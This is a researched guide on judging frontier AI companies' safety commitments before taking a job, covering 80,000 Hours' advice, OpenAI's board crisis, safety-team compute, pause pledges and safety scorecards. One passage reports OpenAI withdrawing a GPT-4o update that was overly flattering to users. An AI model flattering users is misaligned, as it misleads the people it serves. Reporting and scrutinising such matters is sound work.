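# Questions to ask about an AI company's safety commitment before joining it

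## What 80,000 Hours advises, and how the advice changed

80,000 Hours is a British charity that advises people on how to do the most good with their careers. Its name refers to the length of a working life, 40 years at 2,000 hours a year. It publishes career reviews and a podcast, runs a job board and offers free one-to-one advice. In 2025 it narrowed its work, describing its primary focus as helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans (80,000 Hours, 2025). According to 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), many of its staff had already put AI first, and the new strategy extended that priority to the whole organisation.

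People who follow 80,000 Hours' advice soon face an awkward choice, because much of the work on making AI safe happens inside frontier AI companies. These firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general models, so they could also build one that causes a disaster. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the charity's career review, gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". Arden Koehler (2024) explained that the charity rewrote the review in August 2024 because events since the first version had made it more concerned about these jobs. The review's advice on what an applicant should find out about a company is scattered through a longer argument about whether to take such a job at all, rather than set out in a numbered checklist.

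### Why the same employer can be a very good or a very bad choice

80,000 Hours thinks that very powerful general AI could arrive fairly soon and would bring a risk of catastrophe, such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control. It argues that speeding up AI progress leaves everyone less time to prepare, and that most jobs at a frontier AI company do speed it up. Researchers do this directly when they train larger models, while salespeople, recruiters and designers do it by making the company more successful. 80,000 Hours therefore thinks it is a reasonable rule of thumb, though not always a decisive one, to avoid work that has faster progress as a primary effect.

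Safety roles, the jobs whose main purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk, are the exception. The charity includes alignment research (getting models to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside them), some governance work, and information security (protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft). It also includes writing and running a company's safety framework, the published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set threshold. People inside a company have stronger models to study and more computing power than researchers outside. Because each of these jobs targets a specific danger, the charity thinks a person can reduce risk in one even if the company as a whole is making things worse.

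In practice, safety work overlaps with capabilities work, which mainly makes models more powerful. The charity's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Most researchers count it as an alignment technique, but it arguably sped up the whole field, because a model that does what people want is a more useful product. The charity guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but concedes that it is very controversial which research does. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, suggested in a comment under Koehler's post that a better test is how much a piece of work advances capabilities relative to safety, since safer models are also more useful and often more profitable.

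The charity also grades capabilities work by how much it speeds up AI progress. It ranks scaling, the training of larger models on more data, above fine-tuning and applications. That grading is from 2024 and is now out of date. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that the evaluator METR, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, had found the company's AI improving twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was doing the work. If so, someone who turns a finished model into a better research assistant is no longer a minor contributor to the pace of AI progress.

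There are two counterarguments. First, if work on models slows down while the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing, a later breakthrough could use all those chips at once and the dangerous period would go by faster, a scenario known as a hardware overhang. Second, an unusually responsible company that stayed in the lead might keep careless rivals out, set standards that others copy, or warn the world credibly about dangers in its own models. The second argument matters only to someone who believes such a company exists.

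The character of the company matters more for some jobs than for others. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is beneficial however responsible the employer is, but that this is far from true of communications work. An applicant for a security job therefore needs fewer answers about the leadership than an applicant for a job in sales or product. For most jobs outside safety, the charity advises against joining unless the applicant trusts the leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome" about the company as a force for good.

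80,000 Hours also wants applicants to understand the risks, think for themselves, resist social pressure better than average and be able to afford to leave. In 2023 it suggested a financial cushion of at least 6 to 12 months.

### "Someone else would do it anyway"

80,000 Hours gives little weight to the argument that taking a harmful job at a frontier AI company changes nothing because one of the many other applicants would do the same work. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, and doing harmful work better causes more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, in which case an able hire adds to the workforce instead of just displacing another applicant. The charity considers the effect of replacement too hard to model to rely on heavily. It adds that someone who believes a job is harmful has a common-sense moral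 reason not to do it themselves.

The talent shortage is the better of the two practical replies. The person hired may be only slightly better than the runner-up, and 80,000 Hours does not estimate the difference.

The charity is more sympathetic to a related argument. One expert it surveyed noted that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. One more capabilities researcher therefore adds about one six-thousandth to the effort, but might learn enough to lead a new area of safety research. The charity doesn't rule this argument out, but it is wary because people can use such calculations to justify unethical acts, and it tells readers to try hard to learn the same skills elsewhere. The fraction looks too small, though. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom another commenter quoted under Koehler's post, counts only hundreds or perhaps low thousands of people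 who directly push the frontier forward, which would make one person's share several times larger.

### From the 2023 version to the 2024 version

80,000 Hours wrote in June 2023 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic "seem reasonably inclined towards safety". It thought any or all of them might be striking the right balance between staying ahead and being careful, but added that "we're not really sure". It declined to recommend one of the three as a place to work and told readers to form their own views. Some of the people it had consulted held strong opinions about which company was best, but they disagreed substantially.

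The charity cross-posted the review to the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader asked how an engineer was supposed to choose between companies. The choice seemed important, the reader said, because the charity thought that advancing capabilities was probably harmful overall. The charity replied that it had no confident view beyond what the review contained, but agreed that people would find a firm position useful, "or even just a confident list of considerations".

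Over the following year, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost the struggle that followed. Senior safety staff resigned, and a public outcry forced the company to stop using non-disparagement agreements, which barred departing employees from criticising it.

In the August 2024 version, 80,000 Hours partly provides the list that the reader wanted. It starts with a low bar, preferring a company that acknowledges catastrophic risk and has teams working on it to one that does neither. It judged that OpenAI, Anthropic and "to some extent" Google DeepMind cleared this bar and that Meta did not. It then raises specific concerns about OpenAI. The charity had refused to produce its own ranking the year before, but it now passes on one from the outside scorecard AI Lab Watch, which at the time put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third, with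 Meta and Microsoft far behind.

The new advice on evidence is more useful to an applicant because it does not go out of date. Managers and staff will be excited to talk about the good their company does. The charity thinks most of them are honest, but people who doubted the company's decisions are less likely to have joined or stayed, so those who remain give a biased picture. It therefore tells applicants to look for "big expenditures, corporate deals, and other costly investments". A careless company can publish a safety statement as easily as a careful one, but these are costly signals, actions too expensive to take merely for show.

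A huge investment is not necessarily a good signal, however, since it may just as well be a sign of haste. The charity's best example is OpenAI, which had argued that building and releasing AI quickly was safer because society could adapt step by step instead of facing a very powerful system all at once. Meanwhile, Altman was pursuing large ventures in computing hardware, which would make a sudden jump more likely. The charity took the spending as a reason to doubt his sincerity, but allowed that the argument might still be right.

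The advice about roles became stricter as well:

| Subject | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roles that could greatly reduce risk | "Many roles" | "Some roles" |
| Capabilities work | Probably harmful overall, but many roles, especially junior ones, harmless or even beneficial | Avoid it in many cases if faster progress is a primary effect |
| Jobs to avoid without strong trust in the company | Some technical work, such as making very large training runs more efficient; probably marketing, commercialisation and fundraising | The vast majority of jobs, including design, HR, sales and operations |
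| Changing the company from inside | One of the listed advantages | A bonus, and probably not a big reason to join |

### What the advice rests on

For a related article, the charity asked 22 people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to roles that also advance capabilities. They were people it considered best informed and knew to hold a range of views. Eleven replied, and the charity published their answers anonymously. It had run one follow-up survey by the 2023 version and two by August 2024, but it gives no figures for either in the review.

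Eleven answers from a hand-picked group can show that informed people disagree. They are weak evidence of how often people who took such jobs ended up doing good or harm, and the charity offers no data on that. The main survey question was also about kinds of work, not which company to trust. The passages on judging a company are based on public events and the charity's own reasoning, and an applicant can check both.

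80,000 Hours also discloses a conflict of interest in a footnote. Its review links to an article by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies can do to reduce risks. Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The footnote is attached to the link to his article, but the connection matters at least as much later in the review, where 80,000 Hours reports that a scorecard ranks Anthropic first. None of this is evidence that the funder shaped the advice, and 80,000 Hours did not produce the scores. Still, someone with an offer from Anthropic has good reason to seek a second opinion from a source without that tie.

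### What the charity has added since

The review is still dated August 2024, but by 2 September 2026 the charity had added the legal struggle over ending the nonprofit's direct control of OpenAI to its list of concerns, updated the names of some institutions and extended the reading list. The charity listed no rewrite among its releases that autumn. Parts of the text no longer reflect the charity's thinking. It names the leading companies "as of summer 2024" and expects transformative AI "potentially in the next few decades", whereas the charity's current article on timelines puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%.

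Shorter timelines weaken one of the main reasons for joining. The review emphasizes career capital, the skills, contacts and credentials that a person can use later. Benjamin Todd, the charity's co-founder, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview from May 2026, that career capital now counts for somewhat less because there is less time to use it. He would still consider it, because someone who becomes 20% more productive after a year of training can make up for that year in four or five years.

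Todd's short answer on frontier AI companies was still that it's complicated, but he was more concrete than the review about how to judge one. He complained that many people go by a company's good vibes. He would instead treat the companies as political actors whose leaders have mixed motives, then examine particular decisions. He would ask whether a company made the hard choice when it had one, whether it followed through on its commitments, and what people who know its leaders well say about their character. He also wanted applicants to question themselves, since it is very convenient to discover that the most impactful job is at a famous company that pays well. He suggested finding friends who will speak bluntly and giving them a written promise, in advance, about what would count as a reason to act.

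Todd's book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, came out the same month but is less useful on this question. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, its two new chapters on AI cover the job market and why AI is the most pressing issue facing society. Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) interviewed Todd about the book for the charity's podcast, and they spent much of the interview discussing how to plan a career when AGI might come by 2029 or be decades away.

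80,000 Hours has more advice for people who already work at a frontier AI company or expect to soon. *What should you do next?*, a companion page to its video on OpenAI, tells them that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon" and gives three examples of people from OpenAI who used that influence. A group of current employees objected to the company's political activities, which led to clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung left for the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo left to found the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

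Rob Wiblin, a host of the charity's podcast, went further in 2026 and asked all staff at AI companies to reassess whether their current role is their best opportunity for impact, and to move if it is not. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the episode, he thinks that helping with capabilities looks worse than it did, that purely commercial work needs less and less help, and that employees have less and less time to organise as a group. In a later episode he called for more staff to speak up "clearly and visibly". The review advises employees to pick their battles, partly because speaking up can hurt their chances of advancement. An applicant who agrees with Wiblin needs to know, before signing, what happens to people who object at that company.

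## Questions about leadership, the safety team and governance

80,000 Hours made its advice stricter because of events at OpenAI, and an applicant can ask any frontier AI company questions based on those events. Has the leadership kept its word when that was expensive? Does the safety team have resources and the power to stop a release? Who can overrule the chief executive, and can anyone take that power away? The charity raised these concerns itself, but most of the evidence for answering the questions comes from journalists and outside watchdogs.

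### Has the leadership kept its word when that was expensive?

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, which kept control when OpenAI later set up a for-profit company to raise money. The nonprofit was legally bound to pursue OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In November 2023, its board voted to fire Sam Altman for allegedly being dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, and 80,000 Hours writes that Altman appeared willing to take them to Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, where the nonprofit's mission would no longer have bound them. Altman got his job back. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had voted for the firing and told Altman the news. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* that Sutskever soon posted that he "deeply regretted" his part, and that he and several others who had backed the firing left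 the board.

The episode tested OpenAI's promise that the mission came before the business, whether or not the board was right about Altman. Keeping that promise would have meant Altman losing his job, at least until he could persuade the board to change its mind. His defenders can say that the board misjudged him and that employees are free to quit, which may excuse him but doesn't make the promise any more reliable.

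The costly signals that 80,000 Hours recommends looking for are informative only if a careless company would not have sent them. An applicant can therefore look for times when safety and profit conflicted, such as when the company gave up a contract or held back a model, and ask whether a purely commercial company would have done the same. Spending on safety research is weaker evidence if the research also helps sell the product. For OpenAI, one place to start is "The OpenAI Files", in which two watchdog groups collected material on its leadership and safety culture. Fortune (2025) described its sources as legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts. The groups were looking for problems, so the collection is more useful as a guide to documents than as a balanced verdict.

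A safety promise gives false reassurance if the company has not yet had to sacrifice anything to keep it. The commitment to pause is potentially the most expensive promise in a safety framework, and the leading companies have weakened theirs before having to keep them. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), safety grades published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI gave itself room to adjust its requirements if rivals behave differently. Google DeepMind in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta retreated from its own.

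Competition is the common reason for the new conditions. If a careful company stops alone, less careful ones can overtake it, and the world may be no safer. This is a serious argument, but the companies already had competitors when they made the original pledges. An applicant should ask what has changed since then, and which situation would have stopped development under the old policy but not under the new one.

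Recent statements in favour of a pause do not repair the damage. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that this support depends on several well-resourced companies in several countries stopping together on verifiable terms. No company has promised to pause first, so none has yet had to give anything up.

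### Does the safety team have resources and the power to stop a release?

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is processing power, mostly from specialised chips, and researchers need it to run experiments on large models.

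Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn it never received anything close to that amount. It had a far smaller share of the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed each quarter, and leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. Most of the sources said the problem got worse after the fight over Altman, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its share, but one said the team had struggled to get compute from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

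The wording of the pledge made it hard to enforce. One source said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The base was the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so even at 5% a year, the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company bought more chips. Someone who hears a similar promise in an interview should ask what the percentage refers to, when the team will get the compute, and who checks that it does.

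Sutskever and Jan Leike, the team's other leader, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned those who remained. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They wanted more emphasis on testing models in development and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. Goldman (2024) quotes Leike's parting message to OpenAI's employees, in which he said he was counting on them to change the culture.

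More departures followed. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. By August, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left over a few months. People change jobs for many reasons, but so many people leaving one kind of work is a warning, especially when some give the same explanation.

A well-funded safety team may still have no say over releases. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's staff had just nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. That leaves a team little time to find a serious problem, let alone persuade anyone to delay. The best evidence that a safety team has power is a specific release it delayed or changed, with an account of who made the decision. If nobody at the company can think of one, the applicant should ask what would happen if the team objected the day before a launch.

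A safety team is not enough reassurance, even if it publishes good research. The superalignment team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, while its more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute.

### Who can overrule the chief executive, and can anyone take that power away?

OpenAI's board used its legal authority to fire Altman, but had to reinstate him because employees could leave together for Microsoft. An applicant therefore needs to know who holds formal power and whether staff and investors would let them use it. Employees who own shares have a financial reason to side with whoever seems most likely to make the company valuable.

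In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the for-profit arm and turn that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end that control. It completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business and holds equity that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. The Foundation also kept the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the company.

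This outcome was better than critics of the original plan had feared, although some thought the change of legal form would still weaken the nonprofit. 80,000 Hours' review describes the attempt to end the nonprofit's direct control but not how it ended. The formal structure survived mainly because of outside pressure, and it has not faced another test like the one in 2023.

A company's charter and share filings can show who appoints and removes directors, whether those people have money at stake, and how many votes it takes to change the rules. A legal label such as "benefit corporation" is not a substitute for checking these details. Elon Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and quietly gave up that status in May 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later.

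### How to get answers

80,000 Hours warns that current employees are a biased sample. They all chose to join and to stay, so asking more of them does not remove the bias. Those with doubts may also keep quiet. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both. Former employees who talk publicly may be biased in the other direction, since contented ones have less reason to speak. It helps to ask both groups about events rather than opinions, such as when the company last refused the safety team's request for chips, because even someone who loves the company can answer that accurately.

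A company may not answer questions sent in writing. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the scorecard AI Lab Watch, sent questions to several companies in April 2024. A week later, he reported in *Questions for labs* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) that he had received almost no replies. One person responded in a personal capacity and answered none of the questions. Later, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic clarified two of the company's policies in correspondence, and Stein-Perlman raised its score from 45 to 48.

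The questions in *Questions for labs* are still worth asking. Stein-Perlman asked OpenAI what its staff would work on during a pause and whether it stayed financially prepared for one. He asked Anthropic how stockholders could override its independent trust, and Google DeepMind whether Google could do whatever it wanted with DeepMind. An applicant with an offer may find it easier to get answers than an outside critic would, because the company wants to hire them.

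80,000 Hours still recommends the AI Lab Watch scorecard and describes it as continually assessing companies, but Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it in September 2025. He had doubts about the scores even when he relaunched it that May, writing in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information.

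The Future of Life Institute's index is more current. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators:

| Company | Overall grade | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
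| Mistral | F | F |

The governance grade is less relevant to the question about overruling a chief executive than it looks, because only one of its four indicators concerns the company's structure. The other three concern whistleblowing. Reviewers also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The evidence runs to 3 June 2026 and comes mostly from public documents, which the institute could not independently verify. The institute warns that its method may undervalue safety culture, one of the things applicants most want to know about.

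Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the approach penalises companies that publish their models' weights, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That is a reasonable complaint about grades for built-in safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, which a company can write whether or not it releases its weights.

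For an applicant, the most useful part of the index may be the survey at the back. Five companies returned it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Several of its questions would work well in an interview, slightly reworded:

- Did the company release the same version of its latest model that went through the final safety tests?
- Did outside testers finish before staff across the company started using the model?
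- Who paid the testers, and could they publish without the company's approval?
- How many technical staff work mainly on safety research, and how many of them work on future risks rather than current products?
- Which parts of the safety framework has the company not yet put into practice?
- Must it tell the authorities if a model proves too dangerous to release?

A vague reply can be informative too. When the institute asked for the number of technical safety staff, OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams but gave no figures, while Z.ai answered "10+". The published answers need checking against the companies' own documents, because the institute printed the same reply to the first question for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including references to Google's model.

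### The three questions put to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In early 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It lost the contract as a result, which is strong evidence in its favour. However, the limits it defended are narrow. When reporters asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that its use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The weaker pause commitment counts against Anthropic more directly, since a promise to stop even if competitors continued was the part of its safety framework that would have required the greatest sacrifice.

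The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed and credited it with naming an officer responsible for carrying it out. However, one reviewer found "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, which is mildly encouraging, though people can prefer one employer to another without either being safe. A candidate for a safety role should still ask for an example of a release that the safety team stopped.

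Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but its more unusual safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company. According to the Future of Life Institute, the trust can select and remove a growing share of the board, eventually a majority, in stages that depend on time and the company's funding. "Failsafe" provisions let stockholders change this arrangement, though they need larger supermajorities as the trust's power grows. The trust could therefore restrain both the chief executive and the investors, but only while stockholders leave it in place. An applicant should ask whether the trust has chosen a majority of the board yet, how large a supermajority stockholders now need to change the arrangement, and whether a few big investors could reach it together.

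**OpenAI** has the worst record of the three on expensive promises, given the superalignment pledge and the events of 2023. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with reporting regularly on how it disrupts malicious uses of its systems, and with calling for global institutions that could slow development when needed, though making such calls requires little sacrifice. A 2025 decision is somewhat better evidence. OpenAI told the institute that it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o after finding the new version overly flattering. But users already had the update, and flattery is a product flaw as well as a danger, so the decision does not show that OpenAI would give up a profitable release.

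OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews risks under the company's safety framework, but OpenAI's leadership can override it. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. The institute's reviewers praised OpenAI's broad external testing, but OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished only after broad internal use had begun. OpenAI also said it had no written policy requiring it to notify authorities about a model too dangerous to release. The Foundation and its safety committee oversee the leadership. An applicant should ask whether the committee has ever reversed a decision by Altman, and what would stop the staff from siding with him again.

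**Google DeepMind** offers less evidence of either kind about promises that require sacrifice. It dropped its earlier pause commitments, and reviewers saw a gap between Hassabis's public warnings and Google's conduct on regulation. In its favour, it has let outsiders look more closely. After the institute's reviewers noted the lack of a formal audit, the auditing organisation AVERI carried one out. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI took no compensation for the work and refuses cash from frontier AI companies, though it accepts credits for using their models, including DeepMind's.

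DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented its safety framework, a stronger claim than either Anthropic or OpenAI made. It also commissions outside tests for dangers such as loss of control, but it pays the testers and decides what it publishes about their findings. An audit or a test can inform a decision without giving anyone the power to make it. DeepMind belongs to Google, an ordinary for-profit company whose management can presumably overrule Hassabis but has no special duty to do so for the sake of safety. The institute could not tell which internal body, if any, can halt a deployment without the agreement of executives. Someone with an offer should ask for the name of that body and when it last halted a deployment.

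## Questions about the job and the terms of leaving

80,000 Hours tells applicants to judge the job separately from the company, because a job can be useful at an irresponsible company or harmful at a responsible one. A security engineer who protects a model's weights from theft reduces the danger even if the employer is reckless, because whoever stole the model might be worse. A press officer helps the company succeed, which is good for the world only if the company deserves to succeed. This is why the charity sets a high bar for trusting a company before taking most jobs outside safety.

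A job title is only a rough guide to whether the work helps safety. The charity guesses that an operations job can be helpful if it involves coordinating the safety team with the rest of the company. Even if a policy job sounds like safety work, it carries a conflict of interest because the company is helping to shape the rules for itself and its competitors.

The job can also change during the hiring process. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety roles try out for other roles instead. It doesn't say how many companies do this, and a recruiter may simply think the other job is a better match. But after weeks of interviews, an applicant may find it hard to turn down a famous company, even if the offer is for different work.

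Some questions for the hiring manager follow from this:

- What has each person on the team worked on in the past three months?
- Would the company still pay for this work if it did nothing to improve the product?
- What happened to the last person who did this job?
- Who can move someone on this team to other work, how often did that happen last year, and can the person refuse?
- Who decides whether the team may publish what it finds?
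- If the recruiter has suggested a different job, is the original one still open?

The manager wants to fill the post, so it is worth asking a junior member of the team the same questions. An applicant can also ask for the agreed duties in writing. A written record makes a gradual change of role easier to notice, though it won't prevent a reorganisation.

### The dispute over the charity's own job board

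80,000 Hours has to make the same distinction when choosing vacancies for its job board. In February 2024, Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the original career review, defended listing jobs at frontier AI companies "even in non-safety roles", because they could be the best career step for some readers. The board's listings then included IT support and prompt engineering. After a critic complained, the charity removed one software engineering job, saying the role looked potentially more focused on capabilities than the original advertisement had suggested.

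After the news from OpenAI that spring, the charity stopped listing OpenAI jobs that were only loosely related to safety but kept those in information security and direct safety work.

Raymond Arnold, who writes online as Raemon, argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024) that OpenAI no longer deserved the benefit of the doubt. It had not given its superalignment team the promised compute, and its secret agreements with former staff made it hard for outsiders to know what was happening there. Several people had left because they no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. Raemon accepted that some individuals might still do good at OpenAI, but thought they would need unusual skill at keeping their own judgement under pressure, which a public job board cannot select for. He wanted 80,000 Hours to wait for signals of change that OpenAI could not easily fake, such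 as Altman's departure.

Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, but that he saw the board as a list of opportunities rather than approved employers. He defended the security jobs by arguing that even a reckless OpenAI would want to keep its models from competitors, and that the world would benefit if it succeeded. He also thought the safety jobs were worth filling even if the people in them lacked political power and came second to capabilities work. Raemon conceded that the case for the security jobs was at least reasonable.

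A commenter called Elizabeth raised a harder objection. She argued that anyone qualified for OpenAI's safety roles has already heard of the company, so a listing mainly adds the charity's apparent approval. Jeff Kaufman, who defended the general practice of listing good jobs at bad employers, said he was not convinced that seeing OpenAI's safety jobs on the board would change anyone's plans for the better. Barnes did not answer her in the thread. Her point means that finding a job on the board gives an applicant no reason to think better of the company.

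### Can an applicant trust a team's description of itself?

Raemon and Barnes disagreed most sharply over an advertisement for a researcher on OpenAI's Alignment Science team. Most of the duties, such as running machine-learning experiments and writing clean code, could have belonged to a capabilities job. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that it was a capabilities job with some token language about alignment. Barnes did not expect team descriptions to be "straightforward lies", and pointed to the one at the top of the advertisement, which said that the team worked on keeping AI systems obedient to human intent even when humans could no longer supervise them directly.

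He said it would count against listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goal changed to put less emphasis on safety.

Raemon answered that OpenAI had already broken a written promise, so its written descriptions deserved less trust. A description could also mislead without anyone lying. A team might work on current models because the work will help control much more powerful ones, because its members wrongly believe it will, or because "alignment" sounds better than "product". These reasons are very hard to tell apart from outside.

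Barnes's tests are too easy to pass. The superalignment team had an ambitious stated goal and published research within six months of its launch, so it would have passed both tests until the month OpenAI disbanded it, even though it never had the compute it needed. The tests can expose a team that does no safety work, but Barnes is probably right that such teams are rare, since a company would struggle to recruit safety specialists and then quietly give them all other work. The tests can't show whether a company is denying a sincere team the resources it needs. They also suit security staff badly, because much of their work has to stay secret.

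Raemon originally counted OpenAI's decision to lift restrictions on military use among the reasons to distrust its statements. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had changed a rule for its customers and had never promised to keep it. Raemon found this plausible and struck out the example. An applicant listing a company's broken promises should likewise check the original wording to see whether the company made a promise.

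A candidate can't judge a safety job from its description alone, as OpenAI's Preparedness team shows. In 2024 Barnes supported listing the team's jobs because its task was to identify, track and prepare for catastrophic risks. In a later advertisement, OpenAI describes the work as measuring dangerous capabilities, keeping safeguards ready for extreme threats and setting targets under the company's safety framework. The stated goal is still safety, but OpenAI also calls the work paramount to its "ability to continue deploying models safely", so a candidate should ask what the team does when its findings are a reason not to deploy.

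Applicants cannot rely on the 80,000 Hours job board to do this checking. For familiar organisations and types of role, its staff normally look at the details of a vacancy for less than a minute, which is long enough to recognise a team's name but not to find out whether the team has any computing power. Someone considering several years in the job can read the team's recent papers and contact a former member.

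### What users understood, and what the board lists now

Barnes rewrote the warnings during the dispute. By August 2024 the charity said it "posted" jobs at OpenAI instead of recommending them. It had also replaced "considerations" with "concerns about doing harm" for all three leading companies, and added a note about OpenAI's treatment of staff.

Warnings only help if people read them. In an earlier Twitter poll, 55% of 140 respondents said they had not known that the board mixed high-impact jobs with jobs meant mainly to build career capital, and thought this was important. Respondents chose to take part, and the question was not about AI companies, so the poll shows only that some interested users had misunderstood the board. The poll's author considered the problem mostly solved after the charity made changes in 2023, but added in August 2026 that the board looked misleading again, without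 giving reasons.

The charity has since clarified that it does not post capabilities roles at frontier AI companies and that it tries to exclude safety-washing jobs, meaning jobs that look more devoted to safety than they are. It also won't list a job it considers harmful, even if a conscientious person might do less damage in it than someone else, or a job that a person would have to do badly to do good. It admits that it makes mistakes and asks readers to report them.

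80,000 Hours listed 39 jobs at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI in November 2026, and labelled them all as safety, policy or security roles. The policy roles deserve the closest scrutiny because the charity itself warns about conflicts of interest.

80,000 Hours has kept the listings that Raemon wanted it to remove, but its warnings are now much closer to his views. As of March 2026, *OpenAI*, the page about the company on the charity's job board, says that 80,000 Hours recommends almost no roles at the company because of concerns about its safety record. The charity still lists safety and security jobs there because they could be extremely important if OpenAI builds AGI in the next decade.

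On its *Anthropic* page, 80,000 Hours accuses every frontier AI company of "gambling with our future" by racing towards AI that improves itself. It tells readers to take a safety role only if they have a "confident case" that the role will improve safety more than their other options would, and have tested that case on other people. This is stricter than the 2024 review, which presented safety roles as often very good opportunities.

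Comparing a job with the alternatives means looking beyond the 80,000 Hours job board. In July 2026, the charity stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change because it thinks experienced people can do much more good by working on AI (*Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026). It acknowledges that it could be wrong and links to other boards. Its own board still lists plenty of AI safety jobs outside the AI companies, including some at government bodies and independent testing organisations.

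### How OpenAI kept former employees quiet

Barnes's note about OpenAI's treatment of staff linked to an article about clauses that discouraged employees from talking to regulators. Neel Nanda wrote that if a friend wanted to join OpenAI, he would first mention that it had been willing to threaten "millions of dollars of stock you have already been paid".

AI companies pay many employees partly in equity, a share in the value of the company. The equity usually vests in stages, which means that employees earn the right to keep it by working there for a set time. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who revealed the terms in Vox in May 2024 and is quoted by Futurism, OpenAI's exit agreement prohibited former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and from even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the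 agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

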